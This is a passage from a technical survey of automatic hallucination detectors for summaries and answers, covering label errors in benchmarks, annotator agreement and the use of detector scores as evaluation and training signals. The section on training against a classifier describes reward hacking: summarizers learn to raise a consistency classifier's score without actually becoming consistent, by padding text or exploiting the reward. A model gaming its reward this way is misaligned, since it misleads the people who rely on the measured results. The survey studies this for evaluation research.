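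FaithJudge's ranking had six inversions, a clear improvement on 16, but the comparison favors FaithJudge because it was given human annotations of the same articles. It also missed more errors by some models than by others. Tamber and colleagues note that it flagged noticeably fewer summaries by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen than the annotators had marked as unwanted. These three models had the highest rates of unwanted hallucinations, so the uneven detection made the worst models look closer to the rest.

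Tamber and colleagues also tested whether the choice of judge affects FaithJudge's results by having three models judge each other's 511 responses and their own. The table shows how many responses each judge labeled as hallucinated.

| Model judged | Judge: o3-mini-high | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini-high | 64 | 29 | 94 |
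| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

No judge ranked itself above a model that the other two judges ranked above it, so these results show no sign of judges favouring their own output. The judges' error counts varied far more than their rankings. o3-mini-high's error rate ranged from 6% to 18% depending on the judge, yet all three judges put Llama 4 Maverick last. They disagreed only about the order of the other two models, which were two responses apart when Gemini 2.0 Flash was the judge.

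## ClearFacts: errors and ambiguity in the human labels

Faulty human labels can make detectors look less accurate than they are and can misrank them. Seo and colleagues rechecked the doubtful labels in a sample of 1,749 examples and found 117 wrong labels and 159 examples with no clear answer. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the unclear examples, all nine detectors they compared scored higher, but MiniCheck-7B fell from second to fifth. However, they had used language models to choose which labels to recheck, which probably favoured the language models in the ranking.

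### How the audit worked

The examples came from 14 benchmarks: the eleven in LLM-AggreFact plus SciFact, Hover and CoverBench. Seo and colleagues first had a language model discard claims that nobody could verify as written, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where "this" could refer to anything. They also dropped claims that nearly copied the document, and sampled about equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. An example took about four minutes to check by hand, so they narrowed the sample down in stages:

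1. Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example and explained their verdicts. In 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Three LLM judges, all based on GPT-4o-mini, assessed the explanations. One checked that the explanation covered every part of the claim, one that it led to the stated verdict, and one that each step was sound. Only examples with the approval of all three went forward, which left 344.
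3. Two of the paper's authors read each of the 344 examples together with the model's explanation. They decided whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything in it was debatable.

If both readers found the reasoning correct and saw nothing debatable, the human label counted as wrong. If both found it incorrect and saw nothing debatable, the model counted as wrong. All other cases counted as ambiguous. At first the two readers agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, so the team reviewed many of the mismatches again to remove careless mistakes.

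| Outcome | Examples | Share of the 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong human label | 117 | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Model error | 68 | 3.9% |

The 159 ambiguous examples form a dataset called GrayFacts. The rest of the sample, with corrected labels, is ClearFacts.

Most of the wrong labels were on claims that the document supported. The original sample had about 870 claims labelled unsupported, and ClearFacts has 693, while the number labelled supported rose slightly. This means that at least about 70 of the 117 corrections changed a label from unsupported to supported.

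The change was largest for the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries from AggreFact, where the number of unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21. In ExpertQA it fell from 50 to 29. Faulty labels seem to be part of the reason detectors had done badly on both datasets.

The wrong and ambiguous labels together make up about 16% of the sample, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the full benchmarks. Their filter discarded about 42% of the claims, many of them vague, so the full benchmarks may contain more ambiguity. On the other hand, balancing the sample raised the share of unsupported labels in some datasets, and most of the wrong labels were of that kind. Nobody rechecked the other 1,405 examples.

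### What makes a case ambiguous

In 38% of the GrayFacts examples, the document gives incomplete or indirect information. For instance, a claim may use a person's full name when the document does not. Another 30% contain wording that can reasonably be read in more than one way. Background knowledge is the main problem in 20%, and rounding is in 10%, such as when a claim gives 1,000 instead of 1,000.3.

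A football report in AggreFact shows the knowledge problem. The claim and the article use different names for a club, "Red Devils" and "United". A model treated the names as equivalent and accepted the claim. A reader who knows that Manchester United are nicknamed the Red Devils would probably do the same, but one who doesn't would find no support for it. The two could disagree even if both read carefully, because a strict definition of consistency requires the source to support everything in the text but doesn't specify how much background knowledge a reader may use.

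### Scores and ranks after cleaning

The table gives macro F1 in per cent. No language model had worked examples in its prompt. The GrayFacts scores use the original labels.

| Detector | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | Rank | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 → 1 | 26.7 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 → 2 | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 → 3 | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 → 4 | 11.1 |
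| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 → 5 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 81.2 | 6 → 6 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 | 79.5 | 7 → 7 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 78.1 | 8 → 8 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 9 → 9 | 13.5 |

MiniCheck-7B gained 7.8 points after the cleaning, while most of the language models gained 10 to 13. Its exact rank is uncertain because the detectors in third to sixth place are within 1.7 points of each other and each score has a standard error of about one point. Its decline relative to o1 is clearer, from 0.7 points ahead before the cleaning to 4.2 points behind afterwards.

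The GrayFacts scores are very low, and the small Llama 3.1 8B did better than o1. Seo and colleagues suggest that benchmarks label borderline cases differently. But the selection method would produce low scores anyway, because GrayFacts includes only examples on which a language model's verdict had differed from the label. Models that resemble the four checkers should therefore do badly, and MiniCheck-7B's higher score doesn't show that it handles ambiguity better. Agreement between models is more informative because it doesn't depend on the labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts.

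### Did the language models bias the audit?

The audit could have favoured language models in two ways. The readers saw a model's explanation before deciding, and a persuasive explanation may have swayed them. They also reviewed a label that MiniCheck-7B disputed only if one of the four checkers disputed it too.

The second problem can make one detector score higher than another that is equally accurate. Suppose detectors A and B are each right 90% of the time, 10% of the labels are wrong, and all these mistakes are independent. Each detector then matches the labels 82% of the time. If people review only the labels that A disputes, and correct the wrong ones, A's score rises to 91.0% and B's to 89.2%. Seo and colleagues left the four checkers out of the ranking to avoid this bias, but o1 and the Llama models are closely related to the checkers and may make similar judgments.

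Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, avoided the first problem. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets in *TRUE* and had GPT-4 and PaLM 2 judge them together. Two of the researchers independently judged every disputed example without seeing the original label or the models' verdict, then discussed their differences. The table gives percentages of each sample.

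| Dataset | Label disputed by the models | Label found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues | 39.4 | 16.9 |
| Dialogue replies (BEGIN) | 34.4 | 21.2 |
| Claims about Wikipedia text (VitaminC) | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5 | 6.2 |

When the models disagreed with a human label, the researchers sided with the models about 46% of the time. Many of the disputed labels were therefore wrong, but a model's disagreement alone is weak evidence of an error. The evidence was stronger when the models were more than 95% confident, as more than two-thirds of the labels disputed at that level were wrong.

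Neither study rechecked the labels that the models accepted, so neither could find errors that people and models had both overlooked. Such errors may be common. When Nahum and colleagues' two experts resolved their disagreements, 69% of the changed verdicts went from consistent to inconsistent, usually because one expert had noticed an error that the other had missed. A detector that passes a faulty summary labelled "consistent" is scored as correct, so the published sensitivities may be too high.

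Correcting the labels also changed the ranking of the detectors in this study. GPT-4's ROC-AUC rose from 81% to 93%, and the five language models not used to choose the disputed labels each gained 9 to 11 points. DeBERTa-v3, a small model that the researchers trained on other examples from the same datasets, fell from 84% to 80% and from second place to eighth of nine. It had apparently learned the annotators' bias. Among the examples with wrong labels, 58% were in fact consistent, but DeBERTa-v3 classified only 36% as consistent.

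A classifier trained and tested on labels from the same annotators can therefore score well partly by repeating the annotators' mistakes. This could inflate the score of ThinknCheck, which was trained on LLM-AggreFact's own development set. It is less likely to explain MiniCheck-7B's early lead, because that model was trained on ANLI and synthetic examples.

### How well annotators agree

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale but also allows for a varying number of annotators. The correction for chance matters when errors are rare. If two annotators each call 90% of summaries consistent, they would agree on 82% by chance, so a raw agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

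Annotator agreement (kappa) ranges from 0.34 to 0.81 across the AggreFact source datasets that report it. Even high agreement within a team doesn't mean that another team would agree with it. Tang and colleagues settled 100 conflicting labels by hand, and 98 of the conflicts were between FRANK's crowd workers and Maynez and colleagues' trained annotators, whose own kappa was 0.80. Settling such conflicts by hand is reasonable, but it adds a third opinion and doesn't prove which label is correct.

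Specialists disagree too. On the 660 summaries in the first version of FaithBench, Bao and colleagues report inter-annotator agreement (alpha) of 0.748 for the clear classes, "consistent" and "unwanted". Agreement fell to 0.679 when benign additions counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate class as well. They calculated these figures after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, alpha was as low as 0 in some cases.

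Crowd workers can produce good labels if there are enough of them. Falke and colleagues merged workers' labels for only 50 summaries, giving more weight to reliable workers, and compared the result with labels that two people in their laboratory had agreed on. They didn't measure agreement among the workers. Agreement with the laboratory's labels was already substantial with three workers and levelled off at nine, with a kappa of 0.74. At $0.20 per worker, nine workers cost $1.80 per summary. Kryściński and colleagues cited the study as needing 12 annotations per example for a kappa of 0.75, which slightly overstates the number.

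Nahum and colleagues got much worse labels from workers who had little screening and no training. Three workers judged each text, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.07). Of the texts that all three called consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels.

### Labels for the wrong property

A label can also mislead because it measures consistency in a test meant to measure correctness. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) studies this confusion in question answering, where benchmarks often label answers automatically by comparing them with a short reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and a model answers "Paris, the capital of France", the addition is true but absent from the reference.

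One annotator labelled 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second labelled 300 of them, agreeing with the first at a kappa of 0.81. About 500 of the answers were correct. Several automatic methods then labelled the same answers. The researchers used two prompts with each LLM judge, one to check whether the reference supported the answer and another to check whether the answer was factually correct.

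| Method | Property in the prompt | Correct answers flagged | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Consistency | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Correctness | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Consistency | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correctness | 54 | 58 |
| Entailment model | None | 468 | 6 |

Many of GPT-5.4's 381 false alarms were probably correct judgments of consistency, because the prompt told it to flag anything the reference did not support and to ignore outside knowledge. The false alarms therefore don't show that it judges consistency poorly. Claude Opus 4.7 received the same prompt but seems to have accepted many true claims that the reference did not support. This brought it closer to the human labels, though it may have been the worse judge of consistency. Valjakka and colleagues did not collect human labels for consistency, so their data can't settle which model judged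 it better.

The mismatch is probably smaller in summarization, where the source is a full document and, as Valjakka and colleagues note, consistency is often the intended target. But human annotators can make the opposite mistake there and accept a true statement that the source doesn't contain.

### What the labels can support

If 5% of a test's labels are wrong, even a perfect detector will match only 95% of them. The effect on balanced accuracy can be much larger when inconsistent texts are rare. If 100 of 1,000 summaries are inconsistent and annotators mislabel 5% of each group, they will label 140 summaries inconsistent, 45 of them wrongly. A perfect detector would flag only 95 of the 140, for a measured sensitivity of 68% and a balanced accuracy of 84%. The many overturned labels among the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, where inconsistency is also rare, fit this pattern.

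A detector that scores above such a limit has probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes. Small differences below the limit are also hard to interpret. GPT-4's lead over the original MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact was 0.6 points, and different labels on a few borderline cases could reverse it.

Reporting ambiguous cases separately would remove part of the problem. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* for 2,044 summary sentences, some written by GPT-5. One of their extra classes covers sentences that follow from the document only with outside knowledge. For example, an article said the golfer Jack Nicklaus had worn a green jacket, and a summary said he had won the Masters Tournament. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page for the missing fact, so others can check their decision.

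The other extra class is for sentences whose label depends on how one reads them. One summary of the article about the Chinese paraxylene factory said that the plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article supports this sentence if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move. Ding and colleagues point out that Seo and colleagues' automatic filter can't tell such cases from label errors. People therefore still have to sort them.

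About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, while an average of 9% of sentences across the models depended on outside knowledge. If GPT-5 is near that average, its error rate could be about 6% or 15%, depending on how annotators treat sentences that depend on outside knowledge. Reporting the two categories separately lets users decide whether to count these sentences as errors.

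## Classifier verdicts used as ground truth

Researchers use consistency classifiers to compare models, to clean training data and to provide rewards during training. The classifier's verdicts stand in for human judgement, so its mistakes carry over into the results. Where researchers also collected human ratings, people usually agreed that a model had improved, but the rate of errors the classifier found in the model's outputs could be far from the rate people found. In one study, a classifier passed 95% of the summaries by a model trained to score well on it, while human raters accepted 57%.

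### Scores in published comparisons

*Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* (Zhu, Hinthorn et al., 2020) used FactCC to evaluate FASum, a summarizer that first extracts who did what from an article. The table compares FactCC scores on CNN/DailyMail with human ratings of consistency for 100 of the articles.

| Summarizer | FactCC score (0 to 100) | Human rating (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
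| FASum | 87.8 | 2.74 |
| UniLM | 87.2 | 2.65 |
| FASum without the extracted relations | 85.0 | 2.59 |
| BottomUp | 83.9 | 2.32 |

The four systems rank in the same order in both columns. FactCC was good enough for this comparison, even though the version Zhu and colleagues trained ranked the incorrect sentence higher in 26.8% of Falke and colleagues' pairs.

The score was less dependable for a corrector trained to restore swapped names. Its edits raised BottomUp's FactCC score from 83.9 to 85.3, and people preferred the corrected summary in 42.3% of comparisons and the original in 15.0%. For UniLM, the score fell from 87.2 to 87.0, but people still preferred the correction more often (31.2% against 20.4%). Someone relying on the score alone would have concluded that the corrector did not help UniLM. The human comparison covered only summaries the corrector had changed, which helps explain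 why the score moved so little but not why it fell.

On XSum, the same study reports FactCC scores of 78 to 83, whereas *Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization* reports 23 to 24 for two summarizers. The gap is probably due to the classifier, because Zhu and colleagues trained a separate version for XSum, using the human-written reference summaries as consistent examples. Most of those references contain unsupported details, so this version probably learned to accept additions. Scores from different versions of FactCC are therefore not comparable, even on the same dataset.

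*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes the Vectara leaderboard in a larger benchmark. It cites HHEM's hallucination rates from December 2024, including 1.5% for GPT-4o and 4.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and calls the task "somewhat saturated" for advanced models. But the FaithBench labels imply at least twice the reported rate for GPT-4o, and several leading models exceeded 10% after Vectara changed the articles and the detector. Bang and colleagues compared the LLM judges for their new tests with human labels and found 95% to 97% agreement. HHEM's low rates need a similar check against human labels before anyone treats the task as nearly solved.

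### Similar accuracy, different error rates

Godbole and Jia studied how detectors with similar balanced accuracy perform as evaluators. They ran GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck on the validation set of LLM-AggreFact, all with a threshold of 0.5. They split RAGTruth into its four parts, giving 14 datasets in total, 12 of which contain texts from more than one system.

The two best detectors, MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4 Turbo, had average balanced accuracies of 77.4% and 76.2% but often flagged different claims. On 5 of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of them were flagged by both. For example, if each flags 100 claims and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60 out of 140, or 43%. A developer using a detector to learn what kinds of error a model makes may therefore get different answers depending on the detector.

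Models with similar balanced accuracy can also have opposite weaknesses. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo had a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 68%, while MiniCheck-7B had 67% and 53%. Averaged over all the datasets, GPT-4 Turbo passed 34% of the unsupported claims and rejected 12% of the supported ones, while MiniCheck-7B passed 31% and rejected 16%. Both missed about 70% of the errors in the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, although Seo and colleagues later found that many of the "unsupported" labels there were wrong or unclear.

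These differences strongly affect the error rates a detector gives for whole systems. The table shows the range of these rates, in per cent, for six systems that summarized interviews. A summary counts as wrong if any of its claims is unsupported.

| Evaluator | Balanced accuracy | Claims unsupported | Summaries wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | – | 18.6 to 20.4 | 37.5 to 49.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.5 | 6.3 to 12.7 | 19.2 to 26.9 |
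| MiniCheck-7B | 72.1 | 15.2 to 18.7 | 29.8 to 40.4 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 68.8 | 29.7 to 35.6 | 58.7 to 78.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa had almost the same balanced accuracy, but one flagged far too few errors and the other far too many. GPT-4 Turbo's lowest error rate for whole summaries, 19.2%, was for the system with the highest rate according to human annotators, 49.0%. With only about 100 summaries per system, the annotators' ranking of the systems is uncertain, but chance can't explain the 30-point gap between these two rates.

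A biased error rate can also make a benchmark look closer to solved than it is. The best of the six systems made errors in 18.6% of its claims, but the lowest error rate estimated using GPT-4 Turbo was 6.3%. *HalluLens* may have drawn too optimistic a conclusion from HHEM's low rates for the same reason.

Godbole and Jia traced part of the problem to word overlap. The detectors were biased against heavy rewording. In summaries and long answers, they also caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied the most two-word sequences from the source.

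Splitting long documents into pieces caused further false alarms, because the evidence for a claim may be spread over two pieces. On Wikipedia claims whose sources were longer than 500 words, MiniCheck-7B accepted 84% of the supported claims when it read the whole source and 63% when it read it in pieces of about 500 words.

### Correcting a measured error rate

A detector with sensitivity se and specificity sp flags a share q = p · se + (1 − p)(1 − sp) of a model's texts, where p is the true error rate. Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

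p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

FaithJudge, the LLM judge that uses annotated examples, had a sensitivity of 0.813 and a specificity of 0.867 in the FaithBench test by Tamber and colleagues. If it judged a model with a true error rate of 5%, it would correctly flag 0.05 × 0.813, or 4.1%, of the texts and wrongly flag 0.95 × 0.133, or 12.6%. The measured error rate would be about 17%, and three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms. A model that made no errors would still have a measured rate of 13.3%.

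The formula turns the 17% back into 5% only if the sensitivity and specificity are right. Tamber and colleagues measured specificity on 203 summaries, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 91%. The corrected rate would be about 11% if specificity were 91%, and below zero if it were 82%.

A detector that mistakes rewording for error can rank two models in the wrong order, and correcting the rates may not fix the ranking. In a hypothetical case, it could wrongly rank a model that rewords its sources freely below one that copies from them.

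| | Model that rewords | Model that copies |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5% | 8% |
| Sensitivity | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Specificity | 85% | 95% |
| Measured error rate | 18.3% | 11.1% |
| Corrected with the model's own specificity | 5% | 8% |
| Corrected with the average specificity (90%) | 11.7% | 1.5% |

Correcting both rates with the average specificity makes the better model look even worse by comparison. Applying the same correction to both models can never fix their ranking, because the formula always gives the higher corrected rate to the model with the higher measured rate.

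Classifiers also disagreed with annotators about which of two models made more unsupported claims in RAGTruth's answers to search questions. Annotators found 3.6% of Llama-2-70B's claims unsupported and 8.4% of Mistral-7B's, but MiniCheck-7B flagged 26.2% and 23.9%. Unless the annotators missed many errors, at most 3.6 of the 26.2 points for Llama-2-70B are real errors, so MiniCheck-7B rejected at least 23% of that model's supported claims. By the same reasoning, it rejected at most 4.3% of GPT-4's supported claims. MiniCheck-RoBERTa reversed the order of Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B more clearly, flagging 32.3% of Llama-2-70B's claims and 26.2% of Mistral-7B's.

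Clear reversals like this were rare in the data that Godbole and Jia examined. More often, a detector found a significant difference between two systems where the human labels showed none, or missed one that the labels showed. Across eight datasets, this happened for an average of 20% of system pairs with MiniCheck-7B and 26% with GPT-4 Turbo.

They also tested whether a correction based on one system works for others. For each of RAGTruth's four parts, they took the human labels for one of six systems, used them to correct MiniCheck-7B's error rates for the other five, and repeated this with each system in turn. One method used the formula above, another adjusted the threshold until the measured rate matched the human rate for the labelled system, and a third chose the threshold with the best balanced accuracy. The table gives the average distance, in percentage points, from the human error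 rate.

| Texts | No correction | Formula | Threshold matched to the human rate | Threshold with best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The formula made the estimates worse on three of the four parts, mainly because some systems made too few errors for a good estimate of sensitivity. GPT-3.5's CNN/DailyMail summaries had an error rate of 0.8%, and corrections based on them were off by 65.6 points on average. Corrections based on Llama-2-13B, whose summaries had a 9.6% error rate, were off by 1.8 points.

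For example, suppose a labelled sample contains four errors and the detector catches one. Its estimated sensitivity is 25%, though the true value might be 60%. If its specificity is 98%, correcting a measured error rate of 16% gives 61% with the estimated sensitivity and 24% with a sensitivity of 60%. Godbole and Jia therefore advise against using the best system for calibration.

Even a large labelled sample won't help if it comes from a different kind of text than the one being evaluated. A detector's specificity depends on how freely the model rewords its sources and how long those sources are, and its sensitivity depends on how subtle the model's errors are. For this reason, Godbole and Jia advise researchers to check a detector against human labels on each new kind of text, and to check it on claims from both systems before reporting that one hallucinates less than the other. They recommend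 that benchmark makers include both copied and heavily reworded claims in these checks, and that detector developers report sensitivity and specificity separately.

### Cleaning training data

The unsupported details in XSum's reference summaries teach summarizers to invent details of their own. Goyal and Durrett used DAE, their detector that checks one grammatical relation at a time, to find the unsupported words in the references. They then trained the summarizer BART without rewarding it for predicting those words. Training maximised

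Σ Mᵢ log p(Sᵢ | D, S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁)

where D is the article, Sᵢ is the i-th word of the reference summary, and Mᵢ is 0 if DAE flagged that word and 1 otherwise.

The table compares this method with ordinary training and with loss truncation, an existing method for noisy data. DAE scored summaries of about 11,000 test articles. For 50 of those articles, seven people also judged each summary. The last column gives the average share of them who called a summary factual. All figures are percentages.

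| Training | Words flagged by DAE | Sentences flagged by DAE | Judged factual by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2 | 74.0 | 37.4 |
| Loss truncation | 31.1 | 70.9 | 39.1 |
| Flagged words masked | 23.7 | 61.4 | 46.5 |

The sentence error rate measured by DAE fell by 12.6 points, and the human score rose by 9.1. The human ratings matter because DAE both cleaned the data and scored the result. The ratings support most of the gain, although its exact size is uncertain with only 50 articles.

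A filter like this doesn't have to be precise, because masking a correct word removes only a little training material, while missing an error trains the summarizer to make things up. The version of DAE that Goyal and Durrett used found 83.9% of the words that annotators had marked as wrong, but annotators had not marked 38% of the words it flagged. They picked this version by its results on the test data, so the 83.9% is probably somewhat too high.

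Removing whole summaries worked less well in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023). Roit, Ferret and colleagues dropped every XSum training example whose reference summary an entailment classifier rejected, leaving 60% of the data. Summaries from a T5 model trained on the remaining examples passed the same classifier 74.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% without filtering. But the share that human raters found fully supported rose only from 27.3% to 31.3%, with a margin of error of about 5 points on each figure.

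The filter probably left too many errors in the data. It kept 60% of the training set, but the raters found only 23.6% of XSum's reference summaries fully supported. If the same rate holds in the training set, at least three in five of the summaries that passed the filter were not fully supported.

### Training against a classifier

Roit and colleagues got a much larger improvement by using the classifier as a reward. The summarizer writes a summary, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the article entails it, according to the classifier. A summarizer could earn a high reward with very short or copied summaries, so a second term penalises it for moving away from the word probabilities it had before this training. The full reward for a summary is

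(1 − α) log p(entailed) + α log(π₀ / π)

where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the original and the current summarizer give to the summary, and α sets the strength of the pull towards the original.

The table gives the largest model's results as percentages. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the classifier's highest possible sensitivity given the two columns before it.

| Training | Passed by the classifier | Accepted by human raters | Maximum sensitivity |
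|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9 | 27.3 | 50 |
| Filtered data | 74.5 | 31.3 | 37 |
| Reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 39.0 | 28 |
| Reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7 | 56.6 | 12 |

In the last row, the raters rejected 43.4% of the summaries, but the classifier flagged only 5.3%. Even if every flag was right, the classifier caught only 12% of the summaries that should have been rejected (5.3 out of 43.4). These limits are approximate because the classifier scored the whole test set, while the raters saw summaries of 100 articles. The raters also followed a strict rule of rejecting a summary for any slight deviation from the article.

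Training doubled the share of accepted summaries. Scores on a question-answering metric not used in training also rose, from 41.1 to 54.8. The average summary length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 words, and the share of summary words that also appear in the article rose from 69% to 75%. Raters still judged the new summaries better at covering the main points, and also found them more concise.

Much of the rise in the classifier's pass rate came from errors that it no longer caught. The pass rate and the human acceptance rate both rose by about 30 points, but a classifier that catches at most half of the errors should detect at most half of the improvement. If its sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, it would have flagged at least 21% of the new summaries, but it flagged only 5%.

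Any selection by a detector's score makes that detector underestimate the errors that remain. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries, 100 of them wrong, and a detector catches 80 of the errors. Discarding everything it flags improves the output by leaving only 20 wrong summaries, but rescoring the rest with the same detector would give an error rate of zero. Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts has a similar effect, because a wrong draft is most likely to be chosen when the detector misses its error.

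Training on a classifier's score can make the problem worse because the model learns to write in whatever way raises the score, whether or not the result is consistent. It is likely to learn to join copied phrases incorrectly, since the detectors Godbole and Jia tested missed about half of the most heavily copied errors. It is also likely to learn to pad its text, since Ramprasad and Wallace raised several detectors' scores by adding text without content.

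Other researchers have also used consistency classifiers as rewards. *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning* (2023) reports that summarizers trained on feedback from such metrics improved in both automatic and human evaluations. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) used HHEM both as a reward and as its main measure of hallucination. The researchers added penalties when they saw the model exploit the reward, and report a final hallucination rate of 0.6% as measured by HHEM. This is weak evidence that the true rate is low, because training with HHEM as a reward favours errors that HHEM misses.

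One way to reduce this risk is to use several metrics with different weaknesses. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues) tested six groups of metrics on the output of 37 language models and found that single metrics are often unreliable. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) generate pairs of similarly worded summaries and have several metrics choose the better one. They drop pairs on which the metrics disagree strongly and train the summarizer on the remaining preferences. This should remove many mistakes peculiar to one metric, but not errors that all of them miss.

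A reward model can also learn from real errors. *HARPO* (2026) trains one on RAGTruth's human-labelled summaries and answers, starting from the small language model Qwen3-4B. But RAGTruth's texts come from older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and a newer model may make different errors, particularly once training has changed its style.

### Where automatic verdicts help

Even an imperfect detector can save people a lot of reading. Suppose 500 of 10,000 summaries are wrong and a detector has FaithJudge's sensitivity and specificity. It will flag about 1,670 summaries, including 407 of the wrong ones. Someone who reads only the flagged summaries can find about four-fifths of the errors by reading a sixth of the total. About 1.1% of the unflagged summaries will be wrong.

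Detectors are also fairly dependable at ranking systems whose error rates differ a lot. In a set of long answers that Godbole and Jia examined, annotators found between 7% and 79% of claims unsupported, depending on the system. MiniCheck-7B ranked the six systems correctly except for the two worst, whose error rates according to the annotators were only 3 percentage points apart.

For smaller differences, researchers can combine a few human labels with many automatic verdicts, a method called prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample, and the detector scores both the sample and all the other texts. The estimated error rate is

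h + λ(q − a)

where h is the human error rate in the sample, a is the share of the sample that the detector flags, q is the share of all texts that it flags, and λ is a weight. Suppose people find errors in 6% of 500 summaries, and the detector flags 19% of those 500 but only 17% of all 10,000. The sample was probably slightly worse than average, so the estimate should be below 6%. With λ = 0.23, it is 5.5%.

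False alarms affect a and q equally on average, so they cancel out and the method doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. However, the sample must be drawn at random from the texts being evaluated. To compare two models, people need to label a sample of each model's outputs.

How much the automatic verdicts add depends on the detector and on how common errors are. With FaithJudge's sensitivity and specificity, a true error rate of 5% and 500 human labels, the labels alone give a standard error of about 1.0 point. The simplest version of the method, with λ = 1, increases it to 1.6 points because the detector's many false alarms add noise. The best λ, about 0.23, reduces it to 0.9 points, about as much as labelling another 95 summaries would. If 40% of the summaries were wrong, using the same detector would be equivalent to adding about 425 labels.
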